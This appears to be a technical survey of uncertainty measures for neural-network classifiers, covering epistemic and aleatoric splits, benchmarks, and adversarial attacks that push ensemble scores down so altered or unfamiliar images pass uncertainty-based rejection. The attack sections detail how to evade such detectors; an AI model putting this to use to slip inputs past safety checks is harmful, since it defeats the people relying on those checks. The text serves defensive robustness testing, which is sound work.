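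Wimmer and colleagues also object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of the epistemic and aleatoric parts. If total and epistemic uncertainty share a scale, one might expect both to be at its maximum before learning starts. Subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty then gives an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even if the labels are very noisy. They suggest that this difference can at best be a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

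### Variance, scoring rules and sets of probabilities

The variance split removes two of the objections. Its epistemic part, the ensemble variance, doesn't change when the whole belief shifts to a different p, and its aleatoric part always rises as the belief moves towards 0.5. But the ensemble variance still isn't highest for the learner that knows nothing. It is 0.167 when every p is equally likely and 0.5 when one of two members predicts p = 0 and the other p = 1.

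Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, build a wider family of measures. A scoring rule is a penalty for a probability forecast once the outcome is known, and it is proper if a forecaster can't do better than to state the true probabilities. Let L(q, p) be the expected penalty for forecasting q when p is true, and let D(q, p) = L(q, p) − L(p, p) be the extra penalty for not knowing p. The usual split assumes that the learner forecasts the mean prediction. Hofman and colleagues let it forecast with a randomly chosen member, which gives

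epistemic = (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ D(pᵢ, pⱼ)

aleatoric = (1/M) Σⱼ L(pⱼ, pⱼ)

With the logarithmic penalty, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the aleatoric part is the expected entropy. With the squared penalty, D is the squared distance between two members, and its average over all pairs is twice the ensemble variance. With the zero-one penalty, which depends only on whether the top class was right, D is the highest probability in p minus the probability that p gives to the top class of q. This last version measures uncertainty about the decision, so if every member gives class 1 more than half the probability, the epistemic part is zero, however much the members differ otherwise.

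Credal measures drop the weights on the members. A credal set is a set of probability vectors that the learner considers possible, with no statement about which are more likely. For two classes one can use the interval from the lowest member to the highest. Total uncertainty is then the highest entropy anywhere in the set, called the upper entropy. One proposal takes the lowest entropy in the set as the aleatoric part and the difference as the epistemic part. Another measures the epistemic part by the generalized Hartley measure:

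GH = Σ_A m(A) ln |A|

Here A runs over groups of classes, |A| is the number of classes in the group, and m(A) is the weight that the set gives to the group without dividing it among smaller groups. For two classes, this is the width of the interval times ln 2.

The table below applies these measures to the two beliefs above and to the four members with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Each cell gives the epistemic part, then the aleatoric part.

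| Measure | Every p equally likely | Two opposite members | Four members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, expected entropy | 0.193, 0.5 | 0.693, 0 | 0.192, 0.456 |
| Variance split | 0.167, 0.333 | 0.5, 0 | 0.165, 0.29 |
| Pairwise, logarithmic penalty | 0.5, 0.5 | infinite, 0 | 0.426, 0.456 |
| Pairwise, zero-one penalty | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 | 0.225, 0.2 |
| Credal, range of entropy | 0.693, 0 | 0.693, 0 | 0.368, 0.325 |
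| Credal, generalized Hartley | 0.693, 0 | 0.693, 0 | 0.485, 0.208 |

Only the credal measures give the know-nothing learner the maximum. The pairwise logarithmic measure makes the original complaint worse, because it is infinite whenever one member assigns zero probability to a class and another does not. A weakness of credal measures is that the extreme members alone determine the interval, so ninety-nine members at 0.5 and one at 0.95 give the same interval as a hundred members spread evenly between those values. Hofman and colleagues add that the credal parts obtained by subtraction violate most of the properties one would want, and that nobody has found a fully satisfactory split for credal sets.

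*Epistemic Deep Learning* compares six kinds of model on CIFAR-10 and finds that entropy closely follows the model's confidence, while a credal measure called non-specificity hardly correlates with confidence. The credal measure therefore carries information that entropy lacks, but this result doesn't show whether that information is about missing knowledge.

### Separating the two parts in trained networks

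More training data should reduce epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty roughly unchanged. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on between 1% and 100% of CIFAR-10, with scores scaled so that 1 is the maximum. Expected entropy, the aleatoric measure, fell from 0.71 to 0.05, although the photographs were no less ambiguous. Mutual information, the epistemic measure, fell from 0.23 to 0.07, so the epistemic share of the total rose from 25% to 59%. This makes the split a poor guide to whether to collect more data, because it attributes the largest share of uncertainty to ambiguity in the photographs when the networks have seen the fewest of them.

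The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the method used to produce the ensemble members. Wimmer and colleagues compared deep ensembles with the Laplace approximation, which trains one network, fits a bell curve over weights near the solution and draws members from it. With 1% of the handwritten digits, 99% of the uncertainty was epistemic under the Laplace approximation and 34% under the deep ensemble. Total uncertainty was 0.78 under the Laplace approximation and 0.05 under the deep ensemble.

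One of their complaints is less convincing. When they shrank the digits to 3 by 3 pixels, 98% of the deep ensemble's uncertainty was classed as aleatoric, and they found the low epistemic part suspicious. But shrinking the images that far removes most of what distinguishes one digit from another, and tens of thousands of training images are plenty for learning how the remaining nine pixels relate to the digit, so the split may well be correct.

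Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran the largest test of separation in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented nineteen methods and tested them on two image datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods produce a spread of predictions that can be split into expected entropy and mutual information. The rank correlation between these two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. This means that sorting the images by either part gives nearly the same order.

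Some correlation between the two parts is expected. Ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so networks also have more epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated, from disagreement among human labellers, that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. That estimate may not fully capture a second, arithmetical reason. Neither part can be negative and they add up to predictive entropy, so both are close to zero whenever the mean prediction is nearly certain. A test set full of easy photographs therefore raises the correlation even if the scores are sound. A correlation of 0.99 would still be hard to explain this way.

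The benchmark also compared each kind of uncertainty with an outside standard. For aleatoric uncertainty, the standard was the entropy of the labels that several people gave to the same photograph, and almost every method had a rank correlation with it of 0.37 to 0.46. For epistemic uncertainty, the standard was how well a score detected artificially corrupted photographs, and the best score was often not one based on disagreement between members. Both standards are imperfect. People can disagree about a photograph that a better-informed person would find clear, and corruption also removes information from an image, which is an aleatoric change. The benchmark also covers only networks trained on plenty of data, which may have little epistemic uncertainty left.

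### Does "epistemic" mean "reducible"?

People want epistemic uncertainty to be both the mutual information and the part that disappears with more training data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that no score can always be both. Its construction is like a coin under a cup, where the label depends only on which side is up and every training example is a photograph of the closed cup. Someone who knew which side was up would have no uncertainty about the label, so the aleatoric part is zero and the mutual information is ln 2. More photographs would never reduce that uncertainty, but lifting the cup once would remove it. Jain and Bates's proof that mutual information shrinks in proportion to 1/n doesn't apply here, because it requires data that eventually reveal the parameters.

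Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on what data one can collect. If a hospital's model has high mutual information on scans from a new machine, collecting more scans from the old machine may not reduce it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) adds that even a coin toss, the usual example of pure chance, is partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state.

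Jain and Bates asked where the disagreement in a deep ensemble comes from. A retrained network can give a different prediction because its random starting weights and shuffling differ, or because its training data differ. They simulated new data by randomly reweighting the training examples. For CIFAR-10, they made 25 reweighted versions of the training set and trained 25 networks on each, which let them divide the mutual information between the two causes.

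Randomness in training contributed more uncertainty than reweighting the data did. The part due to reweighting was on average 11% as large as the part due to training randomness on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet, 37% on news articles and 66% on skin photographs with only 900 training images. An ordinary deep ensemble varies only the randomness in training. Its mutual information was 84% to 98% as large as the part due to training randomness, and the rank correlations between the two were 0.94 to 0.97.

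Jain and Bates take this as a justification of deep ensembles that doesn't rely on Bayesian assumptions. With large training sets and a correctly specified model, the two parts together approach the Bayesian mutual information, and the ensemble captures the larger part. But a deep ensemble misses the part due to having seen this training set and not another, which is largest where data are scarce and a user would most want to know about it. Jain and Bates also suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would. A bigger ensemble makes the mean prediction more stable, but its members disagree as much as before, so the mutual information score doesn't fall.

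They cite a similar finding for variance in regression by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), who call methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete". That description seems fair for deep ensembles, though how much is missing clearly varies with the task.

### Choosing a measure for a given use

Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend starting from the decision and how bad each mistake would be. The uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best action. If all misclassifications are equally bad, this is 1 minus the highest probability in the mean prediction. If missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, uncertainty peaks when the probability of disease is 1 in 11 rather than one half, because both actions have the same expected loss at that point.

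Total uncertainty is the natural measure for deciding which inputs to reject, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether the scan was ambiguous or the network had not learned enough to classify it. The exact formula matters little on ordinary data. When Sale and colleagues rejected the most uncertain CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy on the rest was nearly the same for total entropy and total variance. Mucsányi and colleagues found that most methods were within 0.03 of each other in accuracy averaged over all rejection rates, and that only a few beat a plain single network. Someone who only needs to reject doubtful inputs may therefore not need to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They still need labelled test data, because a model whose predicted probabilities are inaccurate can assign low uncertainty to a wrong answer.

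Mutual information is easiest to defend in active learning, where the aim is to estimate how much a model would learn from a label. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that selecting training points by mutual information worked better than selecting them by predictive entropy, even in settings where predictive entropy better estimated the long-run fall in uncertainty. They attribute this to active learning adding only a few labels at a time, which makes the gain from the next label matter more than the eventual gain. In simple models with 1 to 1,000 observations, mutual information tracked the next label's effect on the parameters more closely than it tracked the long-run effect on predictions, though they don't claim that this holds everywhere.

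In theory, mutual information is the better measure for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, but experiments often don't support this. *Position* (2026) lists three studies, including the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which aleatoric scores beat epistemic ones at this task. It makes sense to compute both kinds of score, along with predictive entropy, and compare them on inputs like those the system may receive. A comparison on a small stand-in dataset isn't enough, because for nine of the benchmark's thirteen tasks the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 was a poor guide to the ranking on ImageNet (a rank correlation of 0.5 or less).

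Another option is a separate detector such as the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input is from the training classes in the network's internal features. It was the best detector of corrupted photographs in the benchmark and had no correlation with human disagreement, so it could complement an entropy score. But Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned it on corruptions of exactly the strength used in the test, and its advantage vanished when they made the corruptions one step stronger.

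## Working out which scores move together and which can be moved alone

An uncertainty score can work well on ordinary inputs and still be easy to manipulate. Much of what an attacker gains by changing predictive entropy, mutual information or ensemble variance follows from the formulas, so we can work it out before running any attack.

### Three meanings of "easy to manipulate"

A score can be easy to manipulate in the sense that a small change to the input can move it past a threshold. If an attacker needs an ε of 1/255 to push inputs past a mutual information threshold and 8/255 to push them past a variance threshold, mutual information is easier to manipulate in this sense.

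An attack may also be easy because it takes little knowledge or computation. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) altered the reported chemistry of a wine to inflate a Bayesian neural network's estimate of the wine's value. Attackers who didn't know the network's architecture came about as close to their target as attackers who knew everything.

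Finally, someone who records several scores for each input could notice an attack that moves one score and leaves an odd combination, but not an attack that gives every score a value typical of easy, ordinary inputs.

An attack can be easy in one sense and hard in another. For example, it might need only a tiny change to the input but require the weights of every ensemble member. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency, also treats an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge separately.

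### Comparing scores that have different units

Suppose an attack lowers an input's predictive entropy from 0.647 to 0.056 nats and its ensemble variance from 0.165 to 0. Entropy fell by more, but that doesn't make it the easier score to move, because the two drops are in different units. As *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) points out, entropy is an expected logarithmic penalty and variance is an expected squared error. Comparing percentage drops doesn't solve the problem, because a 5% drop may be enough to bring a score below the threshold, while a 99% drop achieves nothing if the score was already below it.

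One can compare threshold crossings across scores by setting each score's threshold so that the system accepts the same share of clean inputs, say 80%, and then counting how many rejected inputs the attacker gets accepted at each perturbation budget. Converting nats to bits, or averaging the variance over classes instead of summing it, doesn't change the count as long as the threshold is converted too.

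AUROC is comparable for the same reason, since it depends only on how a score ranks the inputs. It can also show that an attack has reversed the ranking. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), the attacker didn't know which of a model's answers about images were correct, so it lowered high confidence scores and raised low ones. This reduced the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones to between 0.26 and 0.46 in all 24 tests.

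But AUROC can also miss an attack. If an attacker raises every input's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and neither does the AUROC, although every input may now be above the threshold and go to a human reviewer. A test of a system with a fixed threshold therefore also needs to count how many inputs cross it.

### Making the mean prediction certain lowers every score

The three scores always stand in the same order:

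ensemble variance ≤ mutual information ≤ predictive entropy

Variance summed over the classes is never greater than mutual information in nats, by Pinsker's inequality. Mutual information is never greater than predictive entropy, because it equals predictive entropy minus expected entropy, which is never negative. For example, if four ensemble members give class 1 probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the summed variance is 0.165, the mutual information is 0.192 and the predictive entropy is 0.647. An attacker who brings predictive entropy close to zero therefore brings the other two scores close to zero.

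Variance also has a ceiling of its own. Adding up the bound on each class's variance, the source of what Toure and Stephens call boundary suppression, gives

V ≤ Σₖ p̄(k)(1 − p̄(k)) = 1 − Σₖ p̄(k)²

The last sum is the squared length of the mean prediction vector. As the probability concentrates on one class, this sum approaches 1, so the variance must approach 0.

With ten classes and a top probability of 0.99, predictive entropy is highest when the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over the other nine classes. It is then 0.010 + 0.068 = 0.078 nats, out of a possible 2.303. Mutual information can't exceed that, and variance can't exceed 0.020, whatever the individual members predicted.

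This makes certainty a convenient target for an attacker who doesn't know which score the system uses. For example, if a ten-class system rejects inputs with mutual information above 0.1 nats, any input whose mean prediction gives one class a probability of at least 98.7% will pass. The attacker can reach that threshold by raising one class's average probability, without computing mutual information.

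An attacker may lower entropy without trying to. Smith and Gal note that class probabilities sum to 1, so an attack that raises the probability of a wrong class tends to reduce entropy. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports this effect in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Three standard attacks designed only to cause errors also lowered its predictive entropy on most of 16 datasets.

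An attacker can lower all three scores without bringing the members' log-odds any closer together. The log-odds of a probability p, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference between the two classes' logits. Suppose an attacker adds 4 to the log-odds of all four members. Their probabilities become 0.998, 0.998, 0.988 and 0.932. Predictive entropy falls from 0.647 to 0.102, mutual information from 0.192 to 0.016 and variance from 0.165 to 0.0015. The gaps between the members' log-odds are unchanged, but near certainty the softmax turns them into tiny differences in probability.

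The change in mutual information also depends on which class the attacker favours. To make class 2 win from this confident starting point, an attacker would have to push the ensemble members back through the middle of the scale, and mutual information would rise to almost 0.2 nats before falling again. Ledda and colleagues describe the same pattern in attacks that change the predicted class, where variance grows until the prediction flips and only then starts to shrink. An attacker who just wants low uncertainty can avoid this rise by strengthening whichever class is already ahead.

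### High entropy doesn't require disagreement

The inequalities also show that high variance implies high mutual information, which in turn implies high predictive entropy. High entropy doesn't imply either of the others, since ensemble members that all output (0.5, 0.5) have high entropy but don't disagree.

Smith and Gal found the same pattern in images of handwritten digits that nobody had attacked. Blending the pixels of two digits produced images unlike any real digit, while blending their codes in an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, produced plausible but ambiguous digits. Predictive entropy was high midway between the two digits for both kinds of blend. Mutual information had a clear peak for the pixel blends but stayed roughly constant for the autoencoder blends, which resembled the training images.

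An attacker can raise predictive entropy by making each ensemble member unsure or by making the members disagree. To raise mutual information, they have to make the members disagree.

### Four moves on the same ensemble

The table shows four changes to the example ensemble. The last column gives the average distance the members' log-odds have to move, which is a rough guide to how difficult each change is for the attacker.

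| Members' probabilities for class 1 | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Ensemble variance | Average change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 (start) | 0.647 | 0.456 | 0.192 | 0.165 | – |
| All at 0.65 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0 | 0 | 1.34 |
| All at 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 | 3.74 |
| All at 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 1.55 |
| Two at 0.99, two at 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.480 | 3.25 |

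Moving every member to 0.65 removes all the disagreement but leaves predictive entropy unchanged, because that depends only on the mean prediction. Someone applying the usual labels would conclude that the input is ambiguous and that the ensemble has nothing left to learn about it. Moving every member to 0.99 makes all three scores low, but it requires shifting the log-odds almost three times as far. Ledda and colleagues designed one attack for each of these moves. Their minimum variance attack makes the members agree, whatever the prediction, and their stabilizing attack pushes the average towards the class that already leads.

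Moving every member's predicted probability to 0.5 raises predictive entropy and lowers mutual information. This would be an under-confidence attack on a system that uses predictive entropy and an over-confidence attack on one that uses mutual information. Only a paper that reports both scores can show this.

Only the last move raises mutual information and variance, and it also raises predictive entropy. With two classes, a variance of 0.48 requires a mean prediction between 0.4 and 0.6, where predictive entropy is at least 0.673.

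Smaller rises in mutual information can leave predictive entropy unchanged. Members at 1, 1, 0.6 and 0 still average 0.65, so predictive entropy stays at 0.647, but mutual information rises from 0.192 to 0.479 and variance from 0.165 to 0.335. In a large ensemble, mutual information could keep rising this way until it equalled the predictive entropy of 0.647. An attacker can therefore move mutual information a long way up or down without changing predictive entropy.

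Expected entropy would show both changes, because it must fall when mutual information rises and total entropy stays fixed. But used alone, it is just as easy to manipulate. If the attacker makes each member certain of the answer it already favours, the four probabilities become 1, 1, 1 and 0. Expected entropy then drops to zero, and mutual information rises to 0.562.

Mucsányi and colleagues found that these two scores rise and fall together on ordinary photographs. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) argue that each score in a sound pair should be unaffected by the kind of uncertainty the other measures, and find that this often fails. A link seen in ordinary data doesn't restrict an attacker, since the formulas fix only the sum of the two scores. It might help a defender, because an input with high expected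 entropy and no disagreement, like the one with every member at 0.65, would stand out among natural images. An input with every member at 0.99 wouldn't stand out, because it looks like an easy photograph on all four scores.

### Which way the gradients push

An attack by gradient follows a weighted sum of the members' own gradients, and each score supplies different weights. With two classes, the weight on member m's probability for class 1, written pₘ, is

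- for predictive entropy: −(1/M) · log-odds of p̄
- for mutual information: (1/M) · (log-odds of pₘ − log-odds of p̄)
- for ensemble variance: (4/M) · (pₘ − p̄)

Predictive entropy gives every member the same weight, −0.155 in the example, so an attacker lowering it pushes all members towards class 1. Mutual information gives weights of 0.39, 0.39, −0.05 and −0.50, and variance gives 0.25, 0.25, −0.05 and −0.45. The signs match for each member. Lowering either score pulls the members towards their mean, and raising either drives them apart. With two classes, an attack designed for variance should therefore often work against mutual information too.

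When all members agree exactly, every weight for mutual information and variance is zero, because both scores are at their minimum and a smooth function is flat there. The gradient then gives no direction to an attacker who wants to create disagreement, and a single FGSM step leaves the input unchanged. Predictive entropy has this problem only when the members agree on 0.5. If they all predict 0.9, following its gradient moves the predictions towards 0.5.

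Two other papers describe ways around the same zero gradient. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) presents a training method that searches for the small input change that most alters the network's own prediction. The divergence between the old and new predictions has zero gradient when the change is zero, so the method uses the second derivatives instead. It does this through power iteration, which turns a starting direction step by step towards the one in which the divergence grows fastest. One step was enough for good results. The attack in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* starts from a random point within the budget, where the two predictions already differ slightly.

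Members of a real ensemble almost never agree exactly, so the gradient is usually tiny instead of zero. PGD uses only the sign of each component, so the size doesn't matter unless a component is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. This may be why Ledda and colleagues got better results by minimising the logarithm of the variance. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient by the variance, which enlarges it without changing its signs.

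An attacker can raise disagreement on real networks by following its gradient. *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples* (2021) presents an attack that follows the gradient of epistemic uncertainty instead of the loss, and it performed about as well as attacks on the loss. If an attack without a random start fails to raise mutual information from near zero, that failure is weak evidence of robustness.

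### Disagreement about a rare class

Mutual information and variance can also move in opposite directions. If an attacker changes two members' probabilities for a class from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.001 and 0.101, the gap between them halves and variance falls from 0.020 to 0.005. But mutual information rises from 0.020 to 0.034, because one member's probability is now about a hundred times the other's.

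This is because the weight for variance depends on the difference between two probabilities, while the weight for mutual information depends on the difference between their log-odds, which becomes very large near 0 and 1. When the members differ only slightly, mutual information is approximately the sum of each class's variance divided by 2p̄, so a class with a mean probability of 1% counts about 50 times as much in mutual information as in variance.

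The advantage shrinks when the disagreement is extreme. When one member in a hundred is certain of a class that the others rule out, the factor is less than 5. Both contributions are then as large as the class's mean allows, but they still go to zero as the class gets rarer. Toure and Stephens make the same point about the exact contribution to mutual information. They therefore prefer the approximation, whose limit stays near one half.

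In screening for a rare disease, an attacker can therefore keep variance low more easily than mutual information while members still disagree about the disease. Mutual information reacts more strongly to this disagreement, so an attacker who wants false alarms can easily raise it by moving some members' probabilities for the disease from 0.1% to a few percent. Neither score is good protection for a very rare class, because an attacker can keep the class's contribution to both scores low by keeping its mean probability low enough.

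### What the formulas can't settle

The inequalities, the ceiling on variance and the flat spot at full agreement are theorems that hold for any ensemble, however its members were trained. They don't determine which sets of predictions an attacker can reach within a given ε. All members receive the same altered image, so the attacker can't set the four probabilities independently, the way they are set in the table.

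Suppose the log-odds of two members of an ensemble each depend linearly on 10,000 pixels. Each member's weights are the sum of a part that both members share, with an average size of 0.01, and a part that has opposite signs in the two members, with an average size of 0.002. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.01 can move the members' average log-odds by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1, but can widen the gap between them by only 2 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 10,000 = 0.4. Pushing both members towards certainty is therefore easier than driving them apart. Attacks often transfer between separately trained networks, which suggests that the shared part is usually substantial, but its size depends on the ensemble.

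An attacker could raise mutual information without pushing the ensemble members in opposite directions if their log-odds already differed. Shifting a confident ensemble's predictions towards 50% would turn the same gap in log-odds into a larger gap in probability.

Arce and colleagues describe a regression case where one can calculate exactly what an attacker can change. In Bayesian linear regression with known noise, the predicted variance at an input x is σ² + xᵀΛ⁻¹x. The first term is the noise, which no change to x can affect. The second is the epistemic part, where Λ⁻¹ describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. This part grows as x moves away from the training data and shrinks as the training set grows. They fitted such a model to only ten points and tried to quadruple the variance at an input in the middle of the data. Even changing the input by one standard deviation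 of the input variables was not enough. In classification the attacker has more freedom, because each member's own entropy also depends on the input.

Experiments don't agree on whether raising or lowering uncertainty is easier. Arce and colleagues found that the predictive entropy of a small digit-reading network was easier to raise than to lower. But they raised it on digits and lowered it on letters, so the two attacks had different starting points. *The Confidence Trap* reports the opposite for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Over-confidence attacks pushed confidence almost to 1, while under-confidence attacks had limited success.

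Its under-confidence attacks had to keep the predicted class the same. Mathematically, this condition barely limits entropy, since a mean prediction of (0.51, 0.49) keeps the label and has 99.97% of the maximum entropy. But the attacker could change only the graph's edges, and the label was sensitive to those changes. Many attempts left the graph unchanged, mostly when the prediction's confidence was already about 0.55.

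## Testing with inputs altered to make the model look certain

A defender can measure how well a score resists over-confidence attacks by running such attacks on test images. The defender searches for the change to each image, within the perturbation budget, that lowers the score most, then counts the images whose scores fall below the threshold. The result depends very much on what the search minimises, because a poor choice leaves the scores high and makes the model look safer than it is.

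### Three objectives for the search

In 2023, Ledda and colleagues compared three objectives for an attacker with white-box access. The minimum variance attack minimises the ensemble variance directly. It makes the members agree, but their shared prediction can be anything, including an even split between the classes.

The auto-target and stabilizing attacks work on the mean prediction. Each picks a class c and minimises

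−ln p̄(c)

which raises the average probability of c. In the auto-target attack, c is the most likely wrong class. Carlini and Wagner had introduced this objective in 2017 to get misclassified images past a detector based on uncertainty. In the stabilizing attack, c is the class that the mean prediction already favours, so the attacker doesn't need to know the correct label.

The auto-target attack raises uncertainty before it lowers it, because the image has to cross the boundary between two classes. Suppose there are two classes and five members, whose log-odds for the correct class are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The table shows what happens if an attacker shifts all five by the same amount.

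| Shift in log-odds | Mean probability of the correct class | Predictive entropy (nats) | Ensemble variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 99.9% | 0.006 | 0.0000016 |
| +2 | 99.4% | 0.035 | 0.000086 |
| 0 (start) | 96.1% | 0.164 | 0.0037 |
| −2 | 80.9% | 0.487 | 0.063 |
| −4 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.159 |
| −8 | 3.9% | 0.164 | 0.0037 |
| −12 | 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.0000016 |

The stabilizing attack produces very low uncertainty scores with a shift of 4. The auto-target attack needs a shift of 8 to return to the original uncertainty and 12 to match the stabilizing attack. If the shift is limited to 4, the auto-target attack ends where uncertainty is highest.

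Whether a test shows this rise depends on which images the tester saves. An attack on accuracy normally saves an altered image once the model misclassifies it, when its uncertainty can be near its peak. Ledda and colleagues saw the rise when they saved images this way. When they always saved the least uncertain image found so far, the scores fell steadily as the budget grew. A test of an uncertainty score should therefore save the image with the lowest score.

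With a large enough budget, even an ordinary attack on accuracy moves an input well past the peak in uncertainty. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports such attacks on 14 networks. In random pairs of one clean and one attacked image, the attacked image had the lower top probability 37% of the time with a budget of 2/255 and 2.3% of the time with a budget of 8/255.

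### Results on familiar photographs

Ledda and colleagues trained ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers on CIFAR-10. They measured uncertainty using a deep ensemble of five networks, dropout trained into a network at rates of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, or dropout added to a network after training. The attacks used 150 steps of PGD, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. With dropout, each step averaged over 30 random runs, and the final scores came from 100 runs.

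They measured ensemble variance and predictive entropy, which the paper labels "aleatoric" although it measures total uncertainty.

With both kinds of dropout, the stabilizing attack lowered both scores more than the minimum variance attack did. Neither attack reduced accuracy. The auto-target attack was less efficient at small budgets. Even at 8/255, it did not always match the stabilizing attack, for example when dropout was added after training.

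Oddly, the attack designed to minimise variance did not reduce it the most. This is probably because the variance objective pushes members above and below the mean in opposite directions, and these pushes partly cancel if the members respond to the same features of the image. The stabilizing attack instead pushes all members towards the same class, and their variance shrinks as they become certain. A defender who tests only the attack that minimises the score directly may therefore overestimate the score's robustness.

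The deep ensemble did worst. It started with about as much uncertainty as the network trained with dropout, but at 8/255 its variance fell to about 10⁻⁶, compared with about 10⁻⁴ for dropout. Ledda and colleagues were surprised that the method with the best reputation for accuracy was the least robust.

### Results on unfamiliar photographs

In a second test, Ledda and colleagues checked whether the scores could still identify images from outside the training classes. They mixed 600 CIFAR-10 photographs with 900 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred other classes, and altered only the CIFAR-100 images. They then rejected the images with the highest uncertainty scores first and measured accuracy on the rest.

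Every prediction on a CIFAR-100 image is wrong, so accuracy starts at 40% at best. A perfect uncertainty score would reject all 900 unfamiliar images first, and accuracy would peak once 60% of the images were rejected. A completely reversed score would reject the 600 familiar images first, and accuracy would fall to zero once 40% were rejected.

Without an attack, all the methods detected the unfamiliar images reasonably well. As the attacks were allowed to alter the images more, the methods began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones. This is worse than rejecting images at random, which would leave accuracy unchanged. Networks trained with dropout were the most robust, particularly against the minimum variance attack.

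### Is the ensemble weak, or only small?

The hundredfold difference in variance is less important than it looks. In the table above, a shift of 2 gives a variance of about 10⁻⁴ and a mean probability of 99.4%, while a shift of 4 gives about 10⁻⁶ and 99.9%. Most systems would accept either prediction. The results on unfamiliar images are stronger evidence that the ensemble was easier to attack, because they show how the attack changes which images the system rejects.

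Ledda and colleagues suggest that an ensemble with more members would be more robust but would need more computation. They tested only five members. This made the attacker's task easier, since the attack used the same five networks that computed the final scores. With dropout, the final scores came from 100 new random runs, so the altered image had to work on runs that the attack had not used. Sampling bias from the small ensemble can't explain the gap, because five members underestimate the variance by only about 20% on average.

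Extra members would help less the more the members have in common. Suppose again that each member's log-odds are linear in the pixels, and that its weights combine a random part shared by all members with a random part of its own. If the two parts are equally large, an attacker can move the average log-odds only 6% less with twenty members than with five. If each member's own part is five times as large as the shared part, the reduction is 39%.

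Some evidence suggests that the shared part is large. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) examined which pixels drove each member's prediction and found little diversity within deep ensembles. Models found by deliberately searching for alternatives used more dissimilar features. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that epistemic uncertainty is close to zero for networks that process graphs, even without an attack.

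The five-member ensemble was therefore weak against this attacker, but the experiment doesn't show whether a larger one would be too. One could test this by training ten networks, attacking five of them and computing the scores on the other five. If the variance also collapses there, the networks share the weakness, and adding more of the same kind will help little.

### A single-network method and image segmentation

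Ledda and colleagues also tested Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), which needs only one network. DUQ learns a central point, or centroid, for each class in the network's internal features. It predicts the class with the nearest centroid and uses the distance to that centroid as the uncertainty. An attacker can move an image towards a centroid without averaging over members. Moving it close to a wrong centroid both changes the predicted class and lowers the uncertainty, so the two goals don't conflict.

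On unfamiliar images, small changes quickly made DUQ's score less useful, but accuracy did not drop to zero at larger budgets. Ledda and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images may start too far from any centroid for an attack to bring them close. The attack's settings may also explain this. The attack on DUQ took 10 steps of 0.001, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.01 (about 2.5/255) from its starting value. If it started from the original image, it would have left most of an 8/255 budget unused.

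Their last test was on image segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. They used a network that outlines objects in photographs, added dropout at a rate of 0.1 and allowed the attack a budget of 2/255. The minimum variance attack lowered the variance overall but had less effect along the edges of objects, where the predicted class has to change abruptly, so some uncertainty is hard to avoid.

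Another attack avoids this by removing the edges. It pushes every pixel towards the class that already covers most of the image, usually the background. This lowered both entropy and variance across the image, including at the edges. The attack also erases the object from the predicted map, which someone looking at the map might notice. A similar attack that assigned a wrong label changed a large region but lowered uncertainty less. The paper illustrates these results with only two photographs, so they show that the attack can work but not how often.

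### Disguising unfamiliar images as familiar ones

Researchers had attacked the detection of unfamiliar images before the 2023 experiments. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues studied single networks that output a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability density to every possible vector of class probabilities. Their main attacks targeted the distribution's differential entropy, which measures how spread out it is.

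One of their networks, which had learned to imitate an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, detected pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.87. Attacking those pictures lowered the AUROC to 0.26. The attack could change each picture by a total length of at most 0.5, which is about 2.3/255 per pixel value if spread evenly.

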